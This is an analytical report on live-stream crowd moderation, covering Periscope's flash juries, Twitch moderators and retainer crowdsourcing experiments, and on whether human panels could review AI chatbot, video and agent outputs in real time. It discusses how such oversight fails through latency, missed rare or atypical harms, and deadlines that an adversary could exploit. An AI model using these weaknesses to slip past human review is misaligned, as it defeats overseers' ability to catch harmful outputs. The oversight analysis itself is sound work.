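# Real-time crowd moderation as a model for human oversight of AI outputs

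## What real-time crowd moderation is and why it might suit AI outputs

In real-time crowd moderation, a small group of people, usually audience members, votes within seconds on whether a comment or a stretch of video in a live stream is acceptable. The platform acts on the vote while the broadcast is still running. Live streaming uses this method because the usual social media process, in which a user complains and an employee reviews the complaint later, comes too late for anyone who was watching. AI systems also produce text, video and actions a piece at a time, so perhaps a crowd could judge their output as it appears and stop it where necessary.

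If a woman is broadcasting from her phone to 2,000 people and one of them posts an insult about her looks, the comment reaches every screen at once and scrolls away within seconds. Deleting it a minute later spares almost nobody. The platform could instead hold every comment until someone approves it. Nobody would then see the insult, but she would be answering questions people typed a minute ago, and the conversation would no longer really be live.

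*Latency* is the time between an item's creation and the moment a verdict on it takes effect. Under *hold and release*, the platform holds content back until the verdict arrives, so slow reviewers make the audience wait. Under *release and remove*, the platform shows content at once and takes it down if the verdict goes against it. Slow reviewers then increase *exposure*, the amount of harmful content people see before the verdict takes effect. A crude measure of exposure for video is viewers multiplied by seconds watched. If 2,000 people watch a violent scene for 15 seconds before it disappears, exposure is 30,000 viewer-seconds, and a verdict in half the time would halve it. Short comments leave less time to act, since people read them in a second or two.

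*Livestreaming Hate* (Sultan, 2019) proposed hold and release for video after a gunman live-streamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Streams from unverified users would reach viewers a few minutes late, and moderation software would use the delay to shut down the bad ones. The same delay would give human reviewers time to vote.

A judgement can also be either a *label* or a *veto*. The platform records a label for later use, such as training a filter or deciding whether to close an account, without holding up the content. A veto stops or removes the content. A label keeps most of its value if it arrives a day late, so nearly all the difficulty of moderating in real time comes from vetoes. The people who judge are *reviewers*, whether or not they are paid, and the reviewers who judge the same item form a *panel*.

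### A proposal for video

*Identifying Unsafe Videos on Online Public Media using Real-time Crowdsourcing* (Mridha, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) describes a design for checking videos before the public sees them. Software first cuts a video into non-overlapping segments. Each lasts at least a time τ, the shortest stretch from which a person can tell whether something is wrong. The platform then sends each segment to several people who are on the site at the time, preferring those who have signed in. Each reviewer answers yes (safe) or no without consulting the others, and the majority decides whether the segment passes. The video passes only if every segment does. This strict rule also creates more chances to reject a harmless video by mistake.

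The system tracks how often each reviewer sided with the majority over a sliding window of recent votes, and uses this score when it combines later votes. Because the score cannot show when the majority was wrong, the platform also mixes in test videos with known answers to find reviewers who lean towards yes or towards no regardless of the video. Reviewers earn credit points for good performance.

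All of this is a proposal, and Mridha and colleagues did not test its accuracy or speed. They surveyed 45 people who watch YouTube daily, and 71% said they would be willing to review. Most would give only a yes or a no, with no detailed feedback (73%, though the wording leaves unclear whether that means 73% of the willing or of everyone). On average they preferred segments of about 140 seconds, with 37 minutes between segments.

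Those preferences fit badly with real-time moderation. If a panel votes at the end of a 140-second segment, it cannot clear the segment's opening until 140 seconds after it happened, so under hold and release the audience would be more than two minutes behind the event. Under release and remove, the whole segment could reach the audience before anyone had voted.

The paper's traffic figures also allow a rough check on whether there would be enough volunteers. Mridha and colleagues put uploads to YouTube at five hours of video every second, or about 129 segments of 140 seconds. Panels of three would have to make some 386 judgements a second. If each volunteer takes one segment every 37 minutes, the site needs about 860,000 volunteers available at any moment. The paper also gives a minimum of 350 visitors a second and an average stay of 40 minutes for mobile users. If the 350 are new arrivals,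 about 840,000 people are on the site at once, of whom roughly 600,000 would be willing to moderate at the survey's rate of 71%. The arithmetic is crude and the survey was tiny, but the estimate suggests that even a site of YouTube's size could not put every video before a panel on these terms and would have to choose which to check.

### Periscope's flash juries

Periscope, a live-streaming app that Twitter owned, put crowd voting in front of the public on 31 May 2016. Its "flash juries" judged the comments that viewers posted during a broadcast, and left the video alone. The accounts that journalists published at the launch agree on most of the procedure:

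1. A viewer reports a comment as abuse, as spam or for some other reason. For the rest of the broadcast that viewer sees nothing more from the commenter.
2. Software picks a few other viewers at random. According to TNW's *You can now moderate comments on Periscope* (2016), it drew them from people who were watching when the comment appeared.
3. Each of them chooses between "abuse or spam", "looks OK" and "not sure".
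4. The voters see the result. If the majority has voted for abuse or spam, the commenter cannot post for 60 seconds. A second verdict of the same kind silences the commenter until the broadcast ends.

Larson reported in *Periscope's new safety features will allow users to report, judge, and ban* that each jury had five members and that the whole sequence, from report to ban, took about 15 seconds. The 15-second figure dates from launch day, so it cannot describe how the juries performed in ordinary use. Reports and votes were anonymous, and both broadcasters and viewers could opt out. The exact counting rule is less clear. Larson wrote that "not sure" counted for less than the other answers, but in her example a comment is removed after two votes for "abuse" and three for "no", which makes sense only if the three were really "not sure".

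Naked Security's *Periscope trolls now subject to flash mob jury of their peers* reports several reasons Periscope gave for having viewers moderate comments. One was that people in a broadcast know what is normal there, and a remark that passes in a comedy show may be out of place elsewhere. Periscope also cited speed. "These comments are gone almost as quickly as they appear," said Aaron Wasserman, a senior engineer at the company, and they do their damage just as fast. He defended the mild first penalty as "a path to rehabilitation", a chance for the offender to stay and behave better.

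Wasserman's remark about speed points to a weakness in the veto. If comments vanish in seconds and a verdict takes 15, most of the audience has already seen the comment by the time the jury convicts, so the veto only affects the commenter's next message. That helps against a person who means to post abuse all evening, but much less against someone who needs to post only once. Larson reported that Periscope planned to address the second case with "auto-flagging". Software would hold the few comments that resembled earlier abuse until a jury had passed them, and let everything else appear immediately.

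Neither Periscope nor Twitter appears to have published any results from the juries, such as how often they convicted, how often they were right, or whether abuse fell. The only figure Wasserman gave was for a different feature, a pop-up warning before users posted a comment containing a profane word. A week after its introduction, 40 to 50 percent of the people who got the warning decided not to post.

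The juries lasted for years. X, formerly Twitter, still has a help page, *How to report content and assign moderators*, that describes a further penalty for repeat offenders, a timed suspension of chat in other broadcasts they enter. In 2018, Social Media Today noted, Periscope also let broadcasters appoint moderators who could mute people, and broadcasters could use moderators, voting or both. That July, Twitter announced that it would also review the accounts of repeat offenders and suspend them, as Gallucci reported in *Twitter Will Suspend Accounts That Repeatedly Troll Live Broadcasts* (2018). The Periscope apps closed on 31 March 2021, according to TechSpot's *Periscope closes after core features were rolled into Twitter*. In a farewell notice preserved by the volunteer group Archive Team, the company cited declining use and rising costs. The juries ended because the app closed, so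 their disappearance is no evidence about whether they worked.

### What moderators do on Twitch

On Twitch, a live-streaming platform best known for video games, each streamer appoints volunteers to moderate the chat instead of relying on juries. Cai, Wohn and Almoqbel (2021) interviewed 21 of these moderators in *Moderation Visibility*, and Cai and Wohn (2022) interviewed 40 in *Coordination and Collaboration*. In both studies, the moderators said they work quickly and mostly alone. Whoever first notices a bad message deletes it, suspends its author for a while (often ten minutes) or bans them permanently. If two moderators punish the same person at once, they notice almost immediately and one of them reverses the duplicate.

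Moderators save discussion for hard cases. They keep a private channel open, usually on the chat service Discord, where they warn each other about suspicious viewers, look up records of past offences and ask for what one moderator called a "second opinion". Sometimes they talk after acting, and sometimes they talk first to avoid over-moderating. The streamer has the final say. Moderators may also check a viewer's history before they decide, which can take several seconds or, in doubtful cases, hours. They ignore some offences because they think attention encourages the offender and the message will soon scroll away.

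Cai and colleagues observed that a one-minute delay in responding could be enough to make a chat chaotic, which helps explain why nobody waits for a vote. Twitch does have a form of hold and release. Its AutoMod tool keeps messages it flags as suspicious out of the chat until a moderator, again acting alone, approves them.

Interviews show how moderators describe their work, but not how often they get it right. Still, the Twitch arrangement is a serious alternative to the jury. One experienced person who acts at once, with colleagues who can undo the decision, is faster than any panel and needs fewer people. This depends on mistakes being easy to reverse with little lasting harm, as when a ten-minute suspension is lifted after one minute.

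### From streams to AI outputs

A chatbot's answer usually appears a few words at a time, and a generated video can be streamed in segments, like live video. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out a task by itself, works through a series of steps, such as running a command, editing a file, sending a message or paying a bill. All three divide naturally into parts, so a panel could judge a paragraph, a segment or a step while the rest was still to come.

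How useful a late veto is depends on what the AI has already done. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine, a correction ten seconds later will probably arrive before the reader takes it. Once an agent has sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file, removing the output can't undo the action, so only hold and release helps. AI systems are easier to oversee in this respect than people on camera, because software can wait between steps and lose only time, while a broadcaster cannot freeze between sentences. For an agent that takes 40 steps, a 15-second vote on every step adds ten minutes, which may be tolerable in a task that would have taken a person all afternoon, but the same delay before every sentence of a chat would make a chatbot useless.

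The weak point of the analogy is the audience. A stream with 2,000 viewers has 2,000 potential reviewers who have been following it, but a chatbot conversation typically has one reader, and an agent at work may have none. The operator would have to recruit strangers, have them ready at the right moment, and show them material that may be private. Periscope's argument from context then counts against using a crowd, because a stranger who sees step 31 of an agent's task has missed the 30 steps that explain it.

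Live audiences already take up the question of whether a picture was made with AI. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) is a study of livestreamed disputes in which digital artists are suspected of having used generative AI. These disputes are about who or what made a picture, whereas a safety panel would have to decide whether an output is acceptable. The study also cites earlier research in which users found jury processes fairer than platforms' current procedures. That is a reason to want a crowd even where a single expert would be quicker, since a company that vetoes its own product's output is judging its own case.

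For the method to carry over from live streams to AI, at least four things have to be true.

1. Reviewers are fast enough. The verdict must arrive before the harm or, if the operator holds the output, before the user gives up. Periscope's 15 seconds and the 140-second segments that YouTube viewers preferred lie on opposite sides of what most uses would allow.
2. Reviewers can judge what they see. An insult is usually plain to anyone who reads it, and a subtle error in a program or a plausible falsehood about a drug is not. Even in chat the surroundings may matter. *Analyzing Norm Violations in Live-Stream Chat* (2023) collected 4,583 comments that Twitch moderators had acted on, and its annotators worked in three stages so that the researchers could tell how chat history, the video and outside knowledge affected the label.
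3. Reviewers are independent. A panel of five improves on one person only to the extent that the five make different mistakes. Moderators who talk a case over on Discord may well reach a better decision, but they no longer supply separate votes.
4. Reviewers are honest. ADL's *Flagged Livestream Comment Vote*, a design guide from the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against hate, recommends voting of the Periscope kind, and concedes that a group of users could band together to have somebody's comments removed.

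## How long a crowd verdict takes

Periscope's flash juries took about 15 seconds to get from a viewer's report to a ban, at least on launch day. A crowd verdict involves five steps: someone notices the item, the platform recruits reviewers, the reviewers decide, software counts the votes, and the verdict takes effect on everyone else's screen. A change that speeds up one step may not speed up another. For example, paying reviewers to stand by gets them to the screen sooner but doesn't make them read faster.

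Noticing a problem can take longer than all the other steps together, though nobody seems to have measured this delay well. Counting the votes takes almost no time. Where a platform relies on complaints, review begins only when a viewer is bothered enough to report something. Freeman (2025), in *Toward Accessible and Safe Live Streaming Using Distributed Content Filtering with MoQ*, writes that several minutes may pass between the start of offensive video and a block by the platform's moderators, if they block the stream at all, but gives no data for this. A platform that sends every item to a panel avoids this delay but needs more reviewers.

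### Getting reviewers to the screen

Researchers have measured recruiting much better, mostly on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Around 2010, the quickest methods there took 56 seconds on average to produce one unchecked answer. Bernstein, Brandt and colleagues, in *Crowds in Two Seconds* (2011), removed most of that wait by hiring people before there was anything for them to do, an arrangement they called a *retainer*. A worker accepts the task in advance, reads the instructions, and is paid an extra half a cent to one cent a minute to keep the browser tab open while doing something else. When a task arrives, the page plays a chime and shows an alert box, and the worker closes the box and starts.

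To see how fast people would come back, the researchers asked them to click on every verb in a paragraph. The page called each worker back after a random delay. Workers knew the maximum delay, which ranged from half a minute to half an hour. The 280 workers completed 1,545 tasks, and the researchers threw out 103 for poor answers.

| Longest possible wait | Pay | Median time to answer the alert | Share who completed the task |
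|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2¢ | 1.77 s | 87% |
| 1 minute | 3¢ | 1.77 s | 87% |
| 2 minutes | 4¢ | 1.91 s | 83% |
| 5 minutes | 7¢ | 2.18 s | 75% |
| 10 minutes | 12¢ | 3.34 s | 66% |
| 30 minutes | 32¢ | 10.32 s | 49% |

Among workers who had waited less than ten minutes, about half (46 to 61%) answered within two seconds and about three quarters (69 to 84%) within three. Those who had waited longer were slower, and many had stepped away.

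A small bonus made workers respond faster. In a second experiment, everyone had a ten-minute retainer, and some workers got an extra 3 cents if they answered within two seconds. Of these, 61% answered in time, compared with 25% of those who had the ordinary alert and no bonus. Within three seconds, the figures were 74% and 50%. The bonus group also completed more than twice as many tasks, 734 compared with 325. The alert mattered even more than the bonus, as workers whose page showed only a large "Go" button, with no sound and no box, took a median of 37 seconds.

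Bernstein and colleagues turned these response rates into a rule for staffing a panel:

r = w / P(arrive ≤ t)

Here w is the number of reviewers wanted, t is the time allowed, P is the share of people who respond within that time, and r is the number to keep on retainer. In their example, they want five reviewers within three seconds, use ten-minute retainers with the bonus, and calculate that they need eight people (7.8 before rounding). That implies a response rate of 64%, somewhat below the 74% they reported for this group. At 74%, they would need seven.

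The eighth person is still worth having, because the formula only makes the average turnout large enough. If each person independently has a 74% chance of arriving in time, seven people on retainer produce a full panel of five about 74% of the time. Eight do so 87% of the time, and ten about 98%.

Keeping eight people waiting at half a cent a minute each costs $2.40 an hour. If a task arrives every five minutes and each person gets 4 cents for it, the total rises to $6.24 an hour, or about $7.70 with bonuses. These are 2011 prices for people who could do other paid work while they waited. People who have to watch a stream continuously can't do that, and will want a regular wage.

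### Waiting for the votes

After answering the alert, a reviewer still has to make a judgment. In the verb experiment, the median worker took another 3.35 seconds to make the first click, so about five seconds had passed before any work appeared.

A crowd can answer a very simple question in about the same time. Bernstein and colleagues built a tool called A|B, in which a user uploads two photographs and asks, say, which sweater looks better. With eight people on retainer, five votes came back in five to seven seconds. A panel of five probably could not go much faster, since the reviewers were already waiting, had only two pictures to look at and could not give a wrong answer. The same researchers note that even a straightforward factual question can take thirty seconds under good conditions.

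How long a panel takes depends heavily on how many of its votes the system waits for. Suppose five reviewers start together and each takes 10 seconds on average. Suppose also that their times follow an exponential distribution, in which a reviewer who has not finished is equally likely to finish in the next second however long he or she has been at it. With five people working, the first vote arrives after 10/5 = 2 seconds on average. Four people are then still working, so the second vote takes another 10/4 = 2.5 seconds, and the third another 10/3. In general, if n people start and each takes m seconds on average, the expected time to the k-th vote is

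m × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)).

| Vote | Five people asked | Eight people asked |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 s | 1.3 s |
| Second | 4.5 s | 2.7 s |
| Third | 7.8 s | 4.3 s |
| Fourth | 12.8 s | 6.3 s |
| Fifth | 22.8 s | 8.8 s |

Waiting for the last of the five reviewers takes 10 of the 22.8 seconds. The exponential distribution ignores the minimum time people need to read, but allowing for it changes little. If each reviewer takes 3 seconds plus an exponentially distributed time averaging 7 seconds, the third vote arrives after 8.5 seconds on average and the fifth after 19.

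A majority of five is three, so if the first three votes agree, the system can stop there without changing the result. If each reviewer has an 80% chance of voting the way most people would, regardless of how fast they vote, the first three votes agree 52% of the time and the average wait for a decision is 11.8 seconds. For an item that splits people evenly, the average is 15.3 seconds. Waits are therefore longest on the items people disagree about, which are presumably the ones where an operator most wants a panel.

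Judging by the table, asking eight people and taking the first five votes cuts the wait from 22.8 seconds to 8.8. This takes three extra people's time and gives more influence to quick voters, who may be quick because they are not looking carefully. Hurrying everyone instead reduces accuracy.

Averages are also a poor guide to how long the system should hold content back. Under the same assumptions, the third of five votes takes more than 15 seconds to arrive about one time in thirteen, and the fifth takes more than 40 seconds about one time in eleven. An operator needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when it passes without a verdict. If the system releases the content at that point, anyone who can slow the panel down can get past it, but if the system blocks the content, a shortage of reviewers shuts down the service.

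### Acting on early signs of agreement

A system can settle on an answer even before people have voted. Bernstein and colleagues tried this with Adrenaline, a camera app that records a ten-second film and has a crowd pick the best still from it. Each worker drags a slider along the film without seeing the other sliders. When at least a third of the workers have stayed within the same quarter of the film for two seconds, the software treats that as agreement and cuts the film down to that quarter for everyone. After three or four rounds, a single picture remains.

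The researchers compared this with a more conventional propose-and-vote method, in which five workers each chose a frame, the software kept the first three choices, and eight workers voted on those. Twenty-four participants each submitted three films and afterwards rated the pictures from 1 to 9.

| Method | Median time | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Early agreement | 11.6 s | 5.8 |
| First worker to answer | 13.6 s | 5.9 |
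| Propose, then vote | 41.9 s | 6.6 |
| Professional photographer | not timed | 6.4 |
| Software | not timed | 4.9 |

Early agreement saved 30 seconds and cost 22 cents a film instead of 53, but its quality rating was 0.8 of a point lower. Individual ratings varied so much (the standard deviations were above 2) that the researchers found it difficult to draw firm conclusions about quality. Early agreement was about two seconds faster than taking the first worker's answer and no better in quality. Its main advantage over that method was predictability, since its times varied less than half as much.

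The first round took most of the 11.6 seconds. One worker typically arrived 2.2 seconds after the request, two more by 2.6 seconds, and at least two were moving their sliders by 5.3 seconds. Agreement took another 4.7 seconds. Later rounds took about three quarters of a second each. Some of the bad pictures came from these later rounds, when the software registered agreement before people had looked properly.

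A yes-or-no veto does not need the slower method's two rounds, so it should take less than 41.9 seconds. Two rounds make sense when reviewers have to find the problem before they can vote on it. For example, one group might mark the sentence in a chatbot's answer that looks false, and another might then vote on that sentence.

The early-agreement rule carries over less well to overseeing an AI agent. When the task is to find a good photograph, a fairly good one will do, so it matters little if two people out of five lingered over the wrong second. But two out of five is not a majority, and two people who pause over a step in an agent's work may only be trying to understand it. The method is more useful for pointing out where in a long video something may be wrong than for deciding whether to stop the agent.

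### Keeping enough people on call

If several tasks arrive close together, they can empty the retainer pool, and the next task has to wait for a new recruit. Bernstein, Karger and colleagues (2012), in *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing*, worked out how large the pool should be, using a formula that telephone engineers use to calculate how often callers will get a busy signal.

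Let c be the number of people the platform tries to keep waiting, λ the rate at which tasks arrive, and μ the rate at which recruits arrive to fill an empty place. The ratio ρ = λ/μ measures the load on the pool. The chance that a task arrives and finds nobody there is

π(c) = (ρᶜ / c!) / (1 + ρ + ρ²/2! + … + ρᶜ/c!).

Such a task waits 1/μ on average, so the expected wait over all tasks is π(c)/μ.

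In the earlier experiments, a new worker arrived about every six seconds. If a task comes in every twelve seconds, ρ is 0.5. A pool of two people then fails 7.7% of the time and a pool of three 1.3%, so three are enough for an operator who will accept one failure in twenty. The operator pays retainer wages only to idle workers, who number c − ρ(1 − π(c)) on average. For a pool of three, that is about 2.5 people, or 1.25 cents a minute. If c is smaller than ρ, the pool stays empty most of the time, because tasks take people out faster than recruits replace them.

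This estimate is too optimistic for moderation for two reasons. First, the model removes one person from the pool for each task, but a panel of five removes five at once. Second, the formula assumes that tasks arrive independently of one another. Bernstein and colleagues say that it holds for any pattern of arrivals, but this is true only for the arrival of recruits. If forty people join a stream together to abuse the broadcaster, the reports come in a burst, and the pool empties far more often than the formula predicts.

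In the 2012 paper, 10 to 20% of workers never responded to the alert. The paper suggests calling a replacement as soon as someone is late, which is cheaper than calling extra people every time.

Bernstein and colleagues show that when k operators combine their pools, the number of spare people they need grows roughly with the square root of k, because their busy periods usually fall at different times. If one operator needs 10 spare people, a hundred operators need 1,000 in total with separate pools but only about 100 with a shared one.

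Their best-known result comes from calling workers before a task exists. They paid workers 3 cents to wait for a minute and then play Whack-a-Mole, a game in which a player clicks on a mole as soon as it appears. After answering the alert, workers saw a "Loading…" message for up to 20 seconds before the mole appeared. Across 373 games by 50 workers, the median time from the mole's appearance to the first mouse movement towards it was 0.50 seconds. Without the early call, it would have been 1.36 seconds. Workers who had watched the message for 20 seconds reacted about as fast as those who had just arrived.

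The half second is only a reaction time, and a verdict takes longer. Clicking on the mole took a median of 1.12 seconds, and spotting a mole in a three-by-three grid is much easier than spotting a dangerous instruction. Bernstein and colleagues also warn that people may be less attentive when the task is not a game. Still, calling reviewers early suits AI systems well because the operator knows when work is coming. The operator can alert the panel when a user presses "send" or when an agent starts to draft an email. Reviewers can then be in place when the text is finished, so recruiting them adds almost nothing to the delay.

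The remaining time is spent on the judging itself, which better scheduling cannot shorten. If a service produces 100 outputs a second, and each needs five people for 10 seconds, then 100 × 5 × 10 = 5,000 people must be reviewing at every moment. Keeping 5,000 reviewers on duty day and night takes 21,000 people working 40 hours a week. At $15 an hour, wages come to about $657 million a year, or 21 cents an output.

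A large service needs proportionally fewer spare people to cover random variation in traffic. If it needs 5,000 people on average, 5,000 would be too few about half the time, but about 5,300, or 6% more, would be enough about 98% of the time. A small service with one output every ten seconds needs five people on average, but must have fifteen, three times as many, to reach the same 98%.

### Viewers who see different moments

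Reviewers are easy to recruit when they are the audience, but they may not all see the same moment of a broadcast at the same time. In *Anatomy of a Personalized Livestreaming System* (2016), Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured the delay on Periscope by filming a running clock with one phone and comparing it with the picture on others. Roughly the first 100 viewers of a broadcast saw it 1.4 seconds late, while everyone who joined after them saw it 11.7 seconds late.

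Periscope treated early and later viewers differently so that it could handle large audiences. It sent each frame straight to the early viewers, which was fast but put a heavy load on the servers. For later viewers, it packed the video into pieces of about three seconds, which their phones had to request. Packing accounted for 3 seconds of the longer delay, and waiting for the phone's next request added another 1.2 seconds. The largest share, 6.9 seconds, came from buffering on the viewer's phone to guard against a bad connection. These delays are averages of ten trials, with an error of under a second, and today's streaming systems will have different delays. Only about 6% of Periscope's broadcasts had any viewers in the slower group, so the longer delay is a problem for popular streams.

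Wang and colleagues considered how video delay affects applause and opinion polls. When a viewer whose video lags taps a heart for a good joke, the broadcaster takes it as approval of whatever came next. That viewer's vote in a poll may also arrive after the poll has closed. In moderation, the same delay could produce a wrong verdict. If a platform asks 2,000 viewers whether "this" is acceptable, some are looking at a fight and others at the quiet street ten seconds earlier. Each vote has to refer to a particular stretch of video, and the safest way to ensure that is to send every reviewer the same clip. Periscope's juries avoided this problem because they judged written comments.

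The delay can also help the platform by reducing how much of a harmful scene viewers see. Suppose a stream has 100 fast viewers and 1,900 slow ones, and a violent scene disappears from every screen 15 seconds after it begins. Each fast viewer has watched 13.6 seconds of it and each slow viewer only 3.3, for a total of about 7,600 viewer-seconds. If all 2,000 had been in the fast group, the total would have been 27,200. This assumes that the platform can erase video already buffered on viewers' phones. If it can only stop sending video, the phones will play several more seconds from the buffer.

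Freeman deliberately makes some viewers wait longer than others. The system uses Media over QUIC, a draft internet standard for live video. A server cuts the stream into segments of about a second and sends each one first to an "analyzer", which checks it. Other viewers who have asked for filtering get the segment only after the analyzer approves it, while those who have not asked do not wait. If the analyzer rejects a segment, the server skips it and resumes the stream with the next acceptable one, so a few bad seconds do not end the whole broadcast.

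In Freeman's test, the analyzer was a simple program that looked for flashing lights, which can cause seizures. Filtering delayed the video by 994 to 1,005 milliseconds, almost exactly the length of one segment. Passing the approval along took less than a millisecond, though everything ran on one machine. For longer distances Freeman gives the greatest delay for a viewer y as

L(y) = p + max R(x) + max F(x) + R(y) + max(G).

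The formula adds five terms: the time from the broadcaster to the server (p), the time from the server to the slowest analyzer (R(x)), the time for the slowest approval to come back (F(x)), the time from the server to the viewer (R(y)), and the length of the longest segment (G). It has no separate term for checking because the analyzer has to finish each segment in less time than the segment takes to play. Otherwise the viewers fall further behind with each segment.

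One panel of people cannot keep up with that, so several panels would have to take turns. Suppose five reviewers watch each segment live, take 10 seconds on average to decide after it ends, and the third vote settles the verdict. With ten-second segments, the opening of each segment waits 17.8 seconds for a verdict, 10 for the segment to finish and 7.8 for the third vote. Each reviewer is busy for 20 seconds, so the stream needs ten people. With one-second segments, the wait falls to 8.8 seconds, but the stream needs 55 people, and each has to make sense of a single second of video.

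Regulators have so far asked for moderators to be present but have not set a response time in seconds. In June 2025 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, proposed that livestreaming services make it clear to their moderators when a user reports a stream that shows a risk of imminent physical harm. It also proposed that these services have human moderators on duty at all hours who can review a stream and intervene while it is live. Staffing one moderator position around the clock takes a little over four full-time people, and staffing a panel of five, which Ofcom did not ask for, takes 21.

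It is unclear whether Ofcom adopted this proposal. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 16 November, announced decisions on the measures still outstanding from that consultation. Its summary covers the detection of child abuse images and terrorist material, bans for offenders and protection against grooming, but does not mention livestream moderators. The summary includes only some of the decisions, with the full set in separate tables, so the omission does not show that Ofcom dropped the proposal. Murray's *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026), the ministerial statement that put the amended codes before Parliament on the same day, does not mention it either. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the codes take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them, so they cannot be in force before mid-January 2027.

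### Holding back an AI system's output

Measured panel times range from about 5 seconds for five votes on a simple choice to about 40 seconds for a proposal followed by a vote. How much this delay matters depends on what the AI system is producing.

A chat user can tolerate a 5-second wait for a reply, but not 40 seconds. Bernstein and colleagues cite the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen, who put the limit at 10 seconds before a user's attention drifts. The user need not wait again for every paragraph, because the chatbot can keep writing while reviewers read, and reviewers can clear later paragraphs while the user is still reading the first. But at 240 words a minute, a reviewer can read only 40 words in 10 seconds. A 300-word reply would have to be split among eight panels, none of which would see the whole answer. If one panel read all of it, the user would wait at least 75 seconds,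 and the five reviewers would spend more than six minutes in total on one user's answer.

A longer hold is tolerable for generated video if the user only wants to watch it. A 40-second wait before playback is a nuisance, but the video can then run without interruption if enough panels work in rotation. A user who steers the video as it appears, as in a game, would notice a hold of even 5 seconds at every move.

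An agent can often wait for a verdict, but the delays add up in a long task where each step depends on the one before. Over 1,000 steps, a 5-second hold adds 83 minutes and a 40-second hold adds 11 hours. An agent defending a computer network against an attack may not be able to wait even 5 seconds. For ordinary office work, it is sensible to hold only the steps that nobody can undo and let the agent work on other parts of the task while it waits.

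Having a crowd review every step is also expensive. If an agent takes a step every 10 seconds and five people each spend 10 seconds reviewing it, all five are fully occupied. For most jobs, it would be cheaper to have one of them do the work.

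## How well people judge when hurried

Giving reviewers less time to look produces faster verdicts. In experiments, hurried people are still mostly right when they flag something, but they flag less often than they should and are especially likely to miss unusual examples.

### Ten pictures a second

Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, sped up a labelling task until people made mistakes, then used software to correct them. A reviewer watches a stream of pictures that changes every tenth of a second and presses the space bar when a target appears, such as a dog. The instructions explain that nobody can catch every dog. After each press, the screen shows the last four pictures so that people don't worry they pressed too late.

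When reviewers watch a fast stream of pictures and press a key on seeing a dog, the dog is off the screen before they press. To measure this delay, the researchers asked 1,000 people to watch polka-dot patterns and react to one colour. They pressed a key an average of 378 milliseconds after the pattern appeared, with a standard deviation of 92 milliseconds. At ten pictures a second, the dog is by then three or four pictures back, and a single press isn't enough to tell which picture the reviewer meant.

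The software therefore spreads each press over several candidates. With the delays from the polka-dot test, a picture that appeared t milliseconds before the press gets a weight proportional to

exp(−(t − 378)² / (2 × 92²)).

A picture shown exactly 378 milliseconds earlier gets a weight of 1, the next picture 0.55, and the one after that 0.09. Each reviewer sees the pictures in a different random order, so the dog has different neighbours each time. When the software adds up the weights from all the reviewers, the dog gets a high total and its neighbours don't. The software labels pictures with totals above a chosen threshold as dogs. It also uses an image classifier's guess about each picture, so the results aren't due to the reviewers alone.

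The researchers measured those results by *precision*, the share of flagged items that are what the reviewers were looking for, and *recall*, the share of such items that the reviewers catch. They used 10,000 pictures, with 500 examples of each of three subjects, and ran similar tests on text. They compared the fast method with a majority vote of three people working at their own pace. Five people saw each item in the fast stream, except the articles, which two people saw.

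| What reviewers looked for | Time per item, own pace | Time per item, fast | Precision, own pace / fast | Recall, own pace / fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1.50 s | 0.10 s | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.94 |
| A person riding a motorcycle | 1.70 s | 0.10 s | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.83 |
| People eating breakfast | 1.90 s | 0.10 s | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.89 / 0.74 |
| Positive tweets | 4.25 s | 0.25 s | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.97 / 0.84 |
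| Words with similar meanings | 6.23 s | 0.60 s | 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.86 |
| Articles on a given topic | 14.33 s | 2.00 s | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.94 / 0.81 |

When people were hurried, precision across the three picture subjects stayed at 0.97, while recall fell from 0.96 to 0.81. Three people working at their own pace spent a combined 5.1 seconds on each picture, while five hurried people spent a combined half a second, about a tenth as much. Doubling the hurried group to ten raised recall to 0.96 and still took a fifth of the unhurried time. The researchers illustrate this with the motorcycle pictures, for which unhurried recall was 0.99, so a small gap may remain.

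These savings are in working time. A verdict still takes longer than a tenth of a second, because a stream of 100 pictures lasts ten seconds and the software has to combine several people's key presses to produce each verdict.

### Using the fast method for a veto

Krishna and colleagues were building collections of labelled pictures, where low recall does little harm because a missed picture of a dog can be replaced with another. They did not study vetoes, so what follows about vetoes is inference.

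In a veto system, any harmful item that reviewers miss reaches the audience. At a recall of 0.96, four in a hundred harmful items get through, and at 0.81, nineteen do. Adding reviewers recovers much of the loss, but 72% of the pictures that people missed were atypical examples of their subject. The researchers warn that the method would tend to find Dalmatians and overlook otterhounds. Reviewers may likewise overlook AI outputs that fail in unfamiliar ways, since these are also atypical.

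A live stream also can't be shown in random order. If a scene takes everyone slightly longer to understand, all the presses come late and mark whatever happened next. Shuffling solves this for pictures because each reviewer sees a different picture next. For video, the operator can cut a wider stretch instead. About 95% of presses in the polka-dot test came between 0.2 and 0.56 seconds after the pattern appeared, so removing the whole second before a press would usually remove the right moment. An operator could shuffle short chatbot answers to different users, but not the steps of an agent's task, which make sense only in sequence.

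The fast method did worst when people had to notice that something was missing. Reviewers asked to press for pictures *without* a dog had a recall of only 0.31 at full speed. Slowing the stream to half a second per picture raised this to 0.90, but the method was then only twice as fast as ordinary labelling. The researchers suggest that a dog catches the eye, while making sure there is no dog means searching the whole picture. Many faults in AI output are also omissions, such as an answer about a medicine that leaves out a dangerous interaction, or a program that never checks the user's password.

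### Rare targets

One picture in twenty showed what the reviewers were looking for. That is close to the share of comments that break the rules in online communities, which *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) puts at 4 to 6%. Harmful outputs from a well-behaved AI system should be much rarer, which is a problem because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that across later experiments, miss rates rose from about 10% to 30 or 40% when targets became rarer and nothing else changed.

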